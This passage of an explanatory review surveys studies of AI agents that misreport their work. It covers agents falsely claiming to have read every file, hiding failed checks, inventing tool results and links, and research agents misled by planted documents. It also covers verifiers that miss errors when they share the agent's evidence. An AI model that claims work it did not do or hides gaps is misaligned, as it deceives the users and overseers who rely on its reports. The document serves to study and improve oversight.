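The best evidence about current models comes from a larger experiment on long documents and code. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by asking them to review every file in a collection and report what they had covered. The five tasks included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's context window, so the agents could have read them all. A program counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result.

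Agents left at least one file entirely unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 68 percent. In 53 percent of those incomplete runs, the agent claimed a full review. In another 28 percent it didn't mention the gap, and in 20 percent it admitted it. The share of incomplete runs in which a model misled the user ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

These figures limit how strongly such reports can support the conclusion that a review was complete. Because 80.4 percent of incomplete reviews produced a report that mentioned no gap, such a report has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.804, or about 1.24. An overseer who knew that 32 percent of reviews were complete could, after reading one, raise her estimate that the review was complete to at most 37 percent. An explicit claim to have read everything would raise it to at most 47 percent.

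Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files, some of which an agent could find only by combining several files. Agents that had opened every file missed 32 percent of the defects, compared with 58 percent for agents that falsely claimed a full review and 77 percent for agents that admitted gaps, though this last group had warned the user. Agents reported a defect 83 percent of the time when they had read all the relevant lines and 2 percent of the time when they hadn't.

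The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler collections didn't reliably produce false claims. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for a request to check one ridership figure. The researchers also developed the tasks mostly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made Claude models look worse. A language model judged what each report claimed, but not what the agent had read.

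Coding agents are much more consistent about running tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of how four coding agents follow a file of project rules, found that Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps with readable tool calls, but it also confirmed 13 exaggerated reports across its experiments. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) helps explain how an agent can run tests and still mislead. Of the false claims it catalogues, 69 percent overstate what the work achieved, and 56 claims treat a partial result or a limited check as proof that the whole thing works.

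### Developers' own tests

Anthropic tested how models summarise coding sessions that show clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features. It gave a model the transcript of a session and asked it to summarise the work as if the work were its own. Some requests began by praising the model for doing a great job. The transcripts were hard cases because the model that originally produced each one had gone on to mislead the user.

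Anthropic reports in its June card that earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Claude Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 but far better than the other models in the comparison. Anthropic calls this and related tests relatively simple, and notes that the transcripts are shorter than those in which such failures usually occur.

Another test asked models to run code, read a file or query a database without giving them a tool to do so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for Opus 4.8 and 89 percent for Opus 4.7. When a prompt referred to something missing, such as an attachment, Mythos 5 avoided inventing it in 82 percent of cases and Opus 4.8 in 91 percent. The same card shows Mythos 5 answering more factual questions correctly than most earlier models, and Anthropic connects the two results by saying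 that the model tends to attempt an answer rather than decline. A model can therefore answer more questions correctly and also be more likely to invent the result of a check it cannot run.

The September card reports that the newer Mythos 5.1 makes fewer false claims of completion, based on about 4,100 simulated sessions in which one model probed another. Anthropic also searched training episodes for final reports that clearly contradicted what the model had done. In the environments that all the compared models shared, the rate fell from 0.59 percent for Opus 4.6, the oldest model, to 0.18 percent for Mythos 5.1. Models released in between ranged from 0.16 to 0.46 percent, so most of the improvement came before the latest release.

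These rates are much lower than those in the review experiment, even for the same model. Anthropic's search flagged Fable 5 in about 0.20 percent of all its training episodes, while Smyth and colleagues found that it falsely claimed a full review in 39 of 100 runs. Anthropic's search flags only clear contradictions and covers every kind of training task, including many where the model presumably finished the work, whereas the review experiment focuses on tasks that agents often leave unfinished. An overseer who gives an agent long reviews should expect a rate closer to 39 percent, though later models may do better.

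### Why agents skip checks and hide failures

Many researchers suspect that training rewards models for appearing to succeed. Developers have a model attempt tasks and reinforce whatever behavior scores well. If the grader sees only the final report, a model may score higher by confidently claiming to have read every file than by admitting that it hasn't read some of them.

A related problem arises when graders mark answers only as right or wrong. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 30 percent chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, so guessing always scores better on average than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would score better only when the chance of being right exceeded 50 percent. Bronder cites a 2025 paper by Adam Kalai and colleagues that explains why right-or-wrong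 grading can favour guesses over admissions of ignorance. But this doesn't explain why a model would guess when it could look up the answer, since the lookup would raise its score. The lookup must also have some drawback, or must have made little difference in training.

Effort may explain why agents skip checks in long reviews, because reading hundreds of lines takes many steps while claiming to have read them takes one sentence. Smyth and colleagues cite research showing that training on short tasks can teach agents to stop early even when they have time left. They also tried requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents. This increased the share of runs in which every file was read, but the reports from the remaining incomplete runs were no more honest. Accurate reporting may therefore need a different remedy from making the check easier. Effort is a poor explanation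 for Bronder's puzzles, where one short call would have been enough to check the answer.

Some evidence links false reports to rewards more directly. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 94 percent of their incomplete reviews. Either the new training didn't carry over to long reviews or rewards are only part of the explanation. Smyth and colleagues did not test the cause.

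Anthropic's evidence is also mixed. In one test, models had access to leaked answers, and a prompt that called using the answers cheating made every Claude model less likely to mention having used them. One would expect this if models had learned to leave out whatever might count against them. But Mythos 5.1 often wrote about a possible grader during training, including in most of its long coding episodes at the start. It still had one of the lowest rates of false reports, so thinking about a grader evidently doesn't have to lead a model to lie to it.

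Training could also produce false reports even if graders are never fooled. If the tasks are easy enough that a model always finishes them, "do the work" and "say the work is done" get the same reward. The model could learn either, and the difference would show only on a longer task. Better graders would not fix this unless training also included tasks that models are likely to leave unfinished.

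Lack of ability explains only part of these failures. Smyth and colleagues found that stronger models within the Claude and GPT families were about as likely as weaker ones to mislead users about an incomplete review. In Soni's experiment, Llama-3.1-70B called tools on 78 percent of the questions that didn't require them, while Qwen2.5-72B, a model of similar size, never did.

Agents can be much more likely to report a tool's failure honestly when the tool signals it clearly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash call a tool that never returned the value it needed. When the tool returned an error, the model always reported the failure honestly. When the tool returned a status of "ok" with the value blacked out, the model invented a value, repeated the blacked-out one or gave a false reason for refusing in 45 percent of cases. The browser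 test also supports this. In 18 of 20 runs, Mistral Small noticed and reported that the login page had returned after the developer ended the session midway through a login.

But Guo and colleagues' broken tools also returned error messages, and most agents still hid the problem. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Guo and colleagues' tasks often required a fixed answer format or were followed by another step, while the model in Sethi and colleagues' experiment had one question to answer and could simply report that the lookup had failed.

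Sethi and colleagues cut the share of dishonest responses from 14.1 percent to 0.9 percent by adding one sentence to the prompt, which told the model to state whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Of 688 questions, 92 got a more honest response and one got a worse one. This suggests that the model could usually recognise a failed lookup when it had to say whether the lookup had worked, though most of the evidence comes from one older model, and a larger Gemini model judged the answers.

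## Experiments on whether a completed check could catch the error

An agent can run every check it reports and still confirm a false claim, because the text a tool returns may leave out the fact that would expose the error. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) examines this problem in a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search a digitised historical archive of 17,807 documents.

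### A search tool that hid its limits

The archive holds 4,772 documents dated 1920. When a user asked for them, the assistant's search tool fetched at most 20, and the text it returned began "Found 20 document(s)". The search worked as designed, but the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text a model reads, wrongly left out the limit. An agent reading that text could not tell from it that 4,752 documents were missing.

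Jeffries found four kinds of defect in the system's formatters. He then built 40 test cases, ten of each kind, and wrote two versions of each tool call's result. One kept the misleading wording, and the other added the information that wording left out. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered a question from each version five times, for a total of 1,200 runs. Jeffries used eight of the cases to refine the grading, and the table covers the other 32.

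| Defect | Example | Unsupported answers, misleading wording | Unsupported answers, clear wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | "Searched the FULL text", after reading at most the first million characters | 120 of 120 | 9 of 120 |
| Completeness | "Found 20 document(s)", when 4,772 matched | 74 of 120 | 0 of 120 |
| Uncertainty | An estimated page number with no sign that it was an estimate | 120 of 120 | 24 of 120 |
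| Provenance | A document's number, with no sign that page scans have separate numbers | 120 of 120 | 113 of 120 |

Clear wording reduced unsupported answers by 62 to 92 percentage points for the first three defects. The completeness figure starts lower because the graders accepted the true statement "the search returned 20 documents" and objected only when an agent gave 20 as the archive's total.

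The reduction for provenance was only 6 points. In those cases the user wanted the number of a page scan, which the tool's output didn't contain. Only 7 of the 120 answers under the clear wording pointed this out. Most gave the document's number instead, even though the output now labelled it "doc". Nearly every document number in the archive is also the number of an unrelated scan, so a user who looks up the wrong number gets a real page from the wrong item. This had already happened once in the live system. Jeffries concludes that software has to reject a number of the wrong type, since labelling it isn't enough.

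The clear versions often contained instructions as well as facts, such as "do NOT tell the user it is absent" when part of a document remained unsearched. The experiment therefore can't show how much the facts alone would have helped. Jeffries also chose cases that he knew were faulty, and the agents could not make another tool call to investigate, so the rates don't indicate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use. But the problem extends beyond one archive. When he told coding agents to look for similar formatters in OpenClaw and Hermes, two popular open-source agent systems, they found one in each.

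### A second checker with the same evidence

Jeffries also tested whether a second model would catch the errors. He wrote one false answer for each case, such as that the archive contains exactly 20 documents from 1920, and asked three models whether the tool's output supported it. For scope, completeness and uncertainty, the models accepted the false answers in all 90 trials with the misleading wording and in none of the 90 with the clear wording. The answers were identical in both conditions, so the wording of the tool's output must have caused the difference. For provenance, the clear wording reduced acceptance only from 18 of 30 trials to 14 of 30.

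Verifiers were little better at catching unsupported answers that agents had written themselves. Across the same three defects, they accepted 92 to 95 percent of these answers, even though each verifier came from a different developer than the agent it checked.

To test whether these models were simply poor at verification, Jeffries took 46 of the agents' false answers about scope and completeness and had two verifiers judge each one, varying the question and the evidence.

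| Question to the verifier | Accepted, with tool output only | Accepted, with the missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence support the answer? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

The verifiers could catch all of these errors, but only when they were given the missing facts and asked whether the answer was correct. A verifier asked whether the answer is supported can reasonably judge it against what the agent saw and ignore any other facts. Asking about correctness without supplying more evidence did not improve the results.

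A verifier that sees only the agent's evidence has the same blind spot as the agent. The tool would have returned "Found 20 document(s)" whether the archive held 20 documents from 1920 or 4,772. A verifier reading only that text cannot tell which is true, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of one for how many documents exist. A more capable verifier, or ten of them, would have the same problem. They could still catch other mistakes, such as an agent writing 25 where the output gave 20. To catch the missing documents, a verifier needs to check the archive independently, for instance with a query that counts the matches without listing them. Similarly, if a download of the transit agency's monthly counts silently left out December, a second agent that added up the same download would get the same wrong total.

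A verifier may overlook a gap even when it has enough information to notice it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on flawed chains of reasoning and found that both had the most trouble with omissions. A checker can find a contradiction or an invented fact in the text, but can only detect an omission by noticing that something is missing.

### What an empty search can show

Agents often have to check that something does not exist, and an empty search is strong evidence of that only if the search would probably have found the thing. Suppose the editor wants to know whether the transit agency has corrected its ridership figure, and she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it has. The agent searches for a correction and finds none. If the search would have found an existing correction 95 percent of the time, she should lower her estimate to about 2 percent. If it would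 have found one only 20 percent of the time, she should lower it only to about 26 percent.

One document in Jeffries's archive is 1,031,201 characters long, and a particular word first appears in it at position 1,000,072. The search tool stopped at one million characters, so it could not have found the word, and its empty result was no evidence that the word was absent. The tool still reported that it had searched the full text.

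A search can also fail because the agent writes the query incorrectly. The blog post *"Not found" is not "does not exist"* describes an agent that searched a workplace chat system to verify an event, got no results, and wrongly told its user that the event had never happened. The agent had typed a person's display name into a filter that expected an ID, and the system returned an empty list instead of an error message. The agent had run another query to check that the tool worked, but that query didn't use the filter, so it could not reveal the problem.

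The post recommends a positive control, which is a search for something known to exist using the same filters. Before searching the agency's 2026 press releases for a correction, the agent could search for a release the editor has already seen, using the same date range and department. If the agent can't find that release, then failing to find a correction isn't evidence that none exists. Even if the control succeeds, the agent could still miss a correction that the agency published on another page or called "revised figures".

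When a search finds no correction, it is safer for the agent to report where it looked and which search terms it used than to report that no correction exists. The exception is a collection small enough to read in full. An agent that has read all 40 of an agency's press releases can say that none of them contains a correction, though the agency might have announced one elsewhere.

### Copies that look like confirmation

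Several results from one search may come from the same source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) examined 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9 percent to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the copies came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndicated material. The true share is probably higher, because many articles' counterparts were missing from the sample and the matching software, which compares wording, recognised none of 200 articles after a language model had rewritten them.

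Metales and colleagues tested whether models count copies as confirmation. They made up claims about invented people, so that the models could not know the answers, and attributed the reports to invented outlets. They then asked four models whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted 80 false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
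|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models accepted claims much more often when reports were copied, and a note that the reports shared a source hardly affected them. The increases for the Gemini models were too small to rule out chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected or declined to judge every claim when given the note. All four models accepted true and false claims about invented people at similar rates, so their verdicts had a likelihood ratio close to one.

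In another version of the test, all three copies came from one outlet. Llama then accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62 percent, which suggests that the number of different outlet names affected both. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to respond more to wording. It accepted every false claim when the three reports used different words, and still accepted 36 percent when a note explained that they were rewrites of one story. It would therefore probably treat a reporter's rewording of a press release as independent confirmation.

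These are older models, and the newest ones may be better at spotting copies. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did well only because the researchers told it where the reports came from, which an agent on the open web usually has to work out. Metales and colleagues also tried removing detected copies before the model saw the evidence. In a test with false claims inserted into 15,084 real articles, this cut the share of copied falsehoods that phi4 accepted from around 60 percent to 9 percent. Removing copies also made the models reject some true claims.

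*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) gives a rule for counting sources. An evaluator traces each source to its "evidence root", meaning the interview, measurement or dataset its support ultimately comes from. A claim passes only if its sources have at least two separate roots.

The number of original sources matters when comparing agents as well as articles, because two agents that agree may have read the same page. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that research agents' reports on common medical, financial and shopping questions draw repeatedly on the same pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a single feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both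 when they decided by majority vote and when another model with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. To catch such an error, a reviewer needs access to the evidence and also has to notice that the agents added a connection the evidence doesn't establish.

### Planted documents

An agent may also come across a false page. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, wrote documents supporting false conclusions on 100 research topics and inserted them among the real search results that research agents received. None of the agents' reports adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7 percent did with one. Planting up to four more documents made little difference.

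Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access, each asked about that document alone, all classified it as misleading. Three of those models also ran the research agents, so the same model could reject a document when checking it was the whole task but build a report on it when it arrived among other results.

Timing made the largest difference. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 percent of reports when they had the document before starting their research, and in 85.5 percent when it arrived just before they wrote the report. Agents that read it early had more chance to find contradictory evidence. Documents laid out like academic papers misled agents in 61 percent of reports, compared with 37.5 percent for documents styled as social media posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research was tested separately with its own web search switched on. It adopted the false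 conclusion in 54 percent of reports when the document came from an apparently authoritative institution and in 8 percent when it came from an obscure one.

Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on one agent system, where 60 to 76 percent of reports had adopted the false conclusion. Telling the agent to treat everything it retrieved as unverified until it found corroboration lowered this share to between 37 and 57 percent, depending on the model. Having a second agent check the finished report claim by claim lowered it to between 20 and 58 percent. The second agent ran on the same model and searched the same collection, including the planted documents, so it could find the false page and take it as confirmation. For one model, both defences together worked slightly worse than either alone.

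*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models adopt a wrong answer from an outside source more often when the answer was already plausible to them. A wrong ridership figure of 12 percent, for example, would be harder to catch than one of 400 percent. Experiments that feed models random wrong values may therefore overstate how well models catch errors.

Agents do resist some falsehoods well. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. These stories were already in circulation, so the chatbots could probably find articles debunking some of them. Zhu and colleagues' agents could not do that for a document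 written the week before.

### Checking one's own answer

The easiest check is to ask a model to review its own answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) found that a model's judgement of an answer depends on how plausible the answer looks. Without new evidence, a wrong answer that seemed right to the model the first time will often seem right again.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handle errors in their own output and errors presented by someone else. On average, models had a "blind spot" of 64.5 percent for errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. Making the model write a word that usually introduces a correction reduced this blind spot by 89 percent on average, so the models mostly could fix the errors but did not start looking for them.

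Starting a fresh session, in which the model sees the work but not the conversation that produced it, made little difference to review scores in one experiment. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Reviews in the original session scored 27.1 percent on a measure that combines finding real errors with avoiding false alarms, and reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent.

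Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7 percent of the errors between them, while replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7 percent. The gain may not have come from independence, since the outside model may simply have been a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the outside model alone, and a weaker outside model scored below the original model's review of its own work. Song reports that he excluded one set of self-reviews because he could not confirm that the model had written them, and that no raw output survives for the original model's other reviews.

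Checking difficult work takes a checker that is good at the task, so using a different model doesn't help much if it can't follow the work. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on advanced mathematics, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of the other models. But Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three checkers compared, struggled to find errors in the stronger models' solutions.

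Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, varied the checkers while keeping the evidence fixed. They gave every procedure the same prepared passages for 300 real claims, without letting any of them search. A single small model gave the right verdict on 186 claims. Asking it five times and taking the majority verdict raised this to 196. They also tested a panel in which models proposed quotations, a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, and another model audited them. When the panel's decisions replaced the small model's, 195 verdicts were right, at about the same cost as the vote. Using a larger auditor, or one from a different family of models, did not make the panel's decisions more accurate or more independent of the original model.

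The researchers then removed the relevant passages and left only ones written for other claims. The procedures should have returned no verdict, but they still returned one for 7 to 14 percent of the claims. The models may have gotten some of those verdicts right from memory, but the passages provided supported none of them.

New evidence helps models correct errors much more than further review does. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a critical survey that found no convincing case of models correcting themselves through reflection alone in general tasks, though correction did work when they received reliable external feedback. Consistent with this, Bronder's model withdrew every unsupported answer once a lookup contradicted it.

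### AI fact-checking compared with expert verdicts

Comparing AI verdicts with those of professional fact-checkers seems a natural way to measure how well these checks work overall. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from early 2025 or before on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale. On a score from 0 to 1 that gives each rating equal weight, ordinary models without search got about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Gemini models. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact articles, GPT-4o reached 0.90.

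That last result is weaker evidence about verification than it seems, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict and the model almost always received the right summary among the others, so it could copy the answer. Web search gave some models a similar shortcut. Even without the summaries, the two GPT search models linked to the PolitiFact article that settled the claim in 44 and 46 percent of their answers. It is sensible for an agent to look for an existing fact-check, but there may not be one for a recent claim, such as a figure in last week's press release on bus ridership.

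A test can also leak the answer through evidence published after the claim. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, sorted the evidence in a standard collection of claims by date. A model's accuracy was 78.2 percent when it saw only evidence that they could date to before the claim, and 84.4 percent when it saw all the evidence. They attribute about half of the difference to hindsight and the rest to the smaller amount of evidence. A second collection, which contained little later evidence, showed almost no difference. Restricting a live search by date doesn't reliably prevent leaks, because websites update old pages. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that Google searches limited to dates before an event still revealed the outcome for 41 percent of forecasting questions.

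Experts disagree with one another, which limits how well any model can score. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study of people asking chatbots to check posts on the social network X, first compared the chatbots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the humans agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that in a later version with 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent among the fact-checkers. Grok almost matched the human rate, but this doesn't show that its verdicts are right, because the experts agreed on only about six posts in ten. Grok and Perplexity agreed with each other on 52.6 percent of the posts both rated, and on 13.6 percent one called the post true and the other false.

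Models seem better at ranking claims than at giving firm verdicts. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored claims on how misleading they were. Its average score rose from 0.37 for claims that PolitiFact had rated true to 0.55 for mostly true, 0.77 for mostly false and 0.90 for false. Scores like these could help an editor decide which claims to check first, but the average for true claims is too high to treat a score as a verdict.

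Agreement with experts also doesn't show whether anyone can repeat the check. Wack and Warren collected Grok's answers to tens of thousands of requests to verify posts in early 2026. Only 30.4 percent of the answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 percent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the remaining 9.8 percent gave a verdict with no evidence. In about seven cases out of ten, then, a reader who doubted the verdict would have had to start the check again.

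## Audits and incident reports from systems in use

The experiments described so far used tasks designed to bring out a particular failure. Commercial products get all kinds of questions, and their developers change them every few months. Audits and case reports show how well AI systems check claims under those conditions. In an audit, an evaluator asks a product a planned set of questions, or collects a set of its reports, and grades every answer or report by the same rules. A case report follows one piece of work closely enough to compare what the agent did with what it told the user.

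### Audits of answers about the news

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the news article a passage came from. The Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied a passage from each article, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose passages for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results, so a tool that searched competently should have found it.

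The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. They seldom signalled uncertainty. ChatGPT, for example, misidentified 134 of its 200 articles but signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok found more of the articles than the free versions but also gave more wrong answers, because they declined less often. If a tool names a source whether or not it has found one, readers can't tell from the answer whether it has.

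Each query had one right answer, which made grading simple, but few people ask a search tool to identify a quotation. The researchers also ran each query only once and expected that a repeat would give different answers. They could see only what the tools returned, so when Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had told its crawler not to access their sites, they could not tell whether it had ignored the instruction or found the text quoted elsewhere.

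The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on a larger audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which used questions audiences had asked. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of four assistants. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages on five qualities, including accuracy, sourcing and context.

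| Assistant | Answers with any significant problem | Answers with a significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page did not support, answers with no sources, and unverifiable statements about sources. Gemini did worst largely because 54 percent of its answers attributed information to a broadcaster, using phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources", but linked to another site or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4 percent of answers.

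The audit may have encouraged the habit. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and EBU suggests that Gemini responded by naming the broadcaster without using its material. But an editor who tells an agent to check the transit agency's data is giving much the same instruction, so she needs to know that some systems will only mention the agency. The broadcasters also had a stake in the result, since the assistants compete with their websites for readers.

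In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, began asking three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about claims that its reporters were about to debunk. For each claim, a reporter wrote a neutral question like one a reader might ask, put it to the models just before the fact-check came out, and asked it again afterwards. In the first five months, Full Fact logged 39 major errors.

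This test is useful because Full Fact asked its first question before its own fact-check existed, and chatbots often check a claim by finding somebody else's fact-check of it. Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, for example, mistook footage of a burning building in Glasgow for the result of an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also placed the fire in Tel Aviv, on Corkidi Street, and added that an Israeli news outlet had first posted the footage on 26 October 2024. The uploader, date and street make the answer read like the work of a journalist who had gone through Wardle's checks on user-generated video.

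Once the fact-check appeared, some models cited it and corrected their answers, but others did not. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly denied that he was the mayor of New York.

The figure of 39 is the number of entries in a list, 33 from before the fact-checks came out and six from after, and one entry can cover several models that misjudged the same picture. The figure is hard to interpret because Full Fact doesn't report how many claims it asked about. The 33 earlier entries mean that at least one model was badly wrong on two-thirds of the claims if Full Fact asked about 50, but on about 7 percent if it asked about 500.

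OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. Full Fact had tested the models through an API instead of the consumer apps, and Google said the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts, not the pictures. This may explain some of the errors, but a model that could not see a picture should have reported that it couldn't, instead of confirming the picture as genuine. Google retested the claims on the Gemini website and said that Gemini "consistently debunked" them, but Full Fact's articles were online by then, and Gemini could have found them.

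### What goes wrong with research agents' citations

Research agents search for much longer than news assistants and write reports with dozens of citations. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used about 1,000 such reports to build DEFT, which sorts failures into 14 types. Five language models proposed categories, and human experts refined them by classifying samples.

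Fabrication was the most common type of failure, at 19 percent of the total. In these cases, the agent wrote professional-sounding terms, methods or references that had no factual support. In another 16 percent of failures, the agent did not gather enough outside information, and in 9 percent it did not cross-check important or conflicting facts. Fabrication tended to occur with poor information gathering, which suggests that agents invent details to fill the gaps their searches leave.

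These percentages are shares of failures, not of reports. The share of fabrications is 20 percent whether an agent has two among ten failures or 200 among a thousand. Developers can use DEFT to decide what to fix first, but editors can't use it to estimate how often they will find an invented reference.

Later audits followed individual citations to the pages they name. Suppose an agent cites the transit agency for the 12 percent rise in bus ridership. This citation could fail in three ways, and each needs a different test. The link might be dead. It might open a real page that doesn't support the figure, such as the agency's list of fares. Or it might open the press release, which supports the figure but could be wrong.

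#### Dead links

In the Tow Center's test, 154 of Grok 3's 200 citations led to error pages. Grok often invented the address even when it had identified the article correctly. Three of the four assistants in the EBU audit also invented links, including some to the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on controversial subjects.

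A link can also die because a real page has gone offline. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) separated the two causes by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It counted a link as invented if the archive had never saved a copy. Across ten models and agents, 5.4 to 18.5 percent of links were dead, and 3.0 to 13.3 percent had probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so some of the pages counted as invented may have been real.

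An agent cannot have read a page that never existed, so whether a dead link ever worked bears on whether the agent checked its source. For four of OpenAI's search models, the archive had no record of any of the dead links, as would be expected if the models were making up addresses instead of copying them from search results. An address that once worked is only weak evidence that the agent opened the page, because the address may have been in the model's training data.

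Rao and colleagues report that research agents invented 10.7 percent of their links, compared with 4.8 percent for models that did a single search. But the study included only two research agents. Google's supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3 percent of its own. OpenAI's invented 3.5 percent, a lower rate than six of the eight single-search models.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. When the researchers gave three models a tool for testing addresses, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1 percent. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the same tool but failed on uptake, one of the five questions, because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. As a result, 7.5 percent of its links remained dead.

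#### Real pages that do not support the claim

A working link may still lead to an irrelevant source. *BizSage* (2026), a paper by the developers of a research system of the same name, used CrossRef, a registry of scholarly publications, to compare the system's references with those of its rivals. One rival had invented only five references in 20 outputs, but about 40 percent of its genuine ones came from unrelated fields. Software that checks only whether a publication exists would accept these references. The developers had an interest in finding fault with their rivals, though anyone can look up a reference.

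The Finnish broadcaster Yle, which took part in the EBU audit, used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that give an impression of research without supporting the text. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked ChatGPT what China exports, neither of the sources it cited contained many of the numbers in its answer. In a different error, Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian television site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, but reported that, according to the site, he had not.

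In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often research agents' citations fail in this way. They ran 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. A program matched the sentences in each report with their citations and fetched the cited pages. A language model then judged whether each page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows five of the models.

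| Model | Link worked | Page on the right topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All of GPT-5.4's links worked, whether or not the pages supported its claims, so a working link was no evidence that the page supported the claim. Checking that the page was on the right topic would have helped only a little. To find out whether it supported the claim, a reader would have had to find the relevant passage and compare it with what the model wrote.

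The true rates of support are probably somewhat higher. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to the earlier uncited sentences too, some of which the agent may have meant as its own comments. The judging model marked a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain, and the researchers calibrated it by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions. But these problems affected every model in the same way, and they don't easily explain why Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5 Mini.

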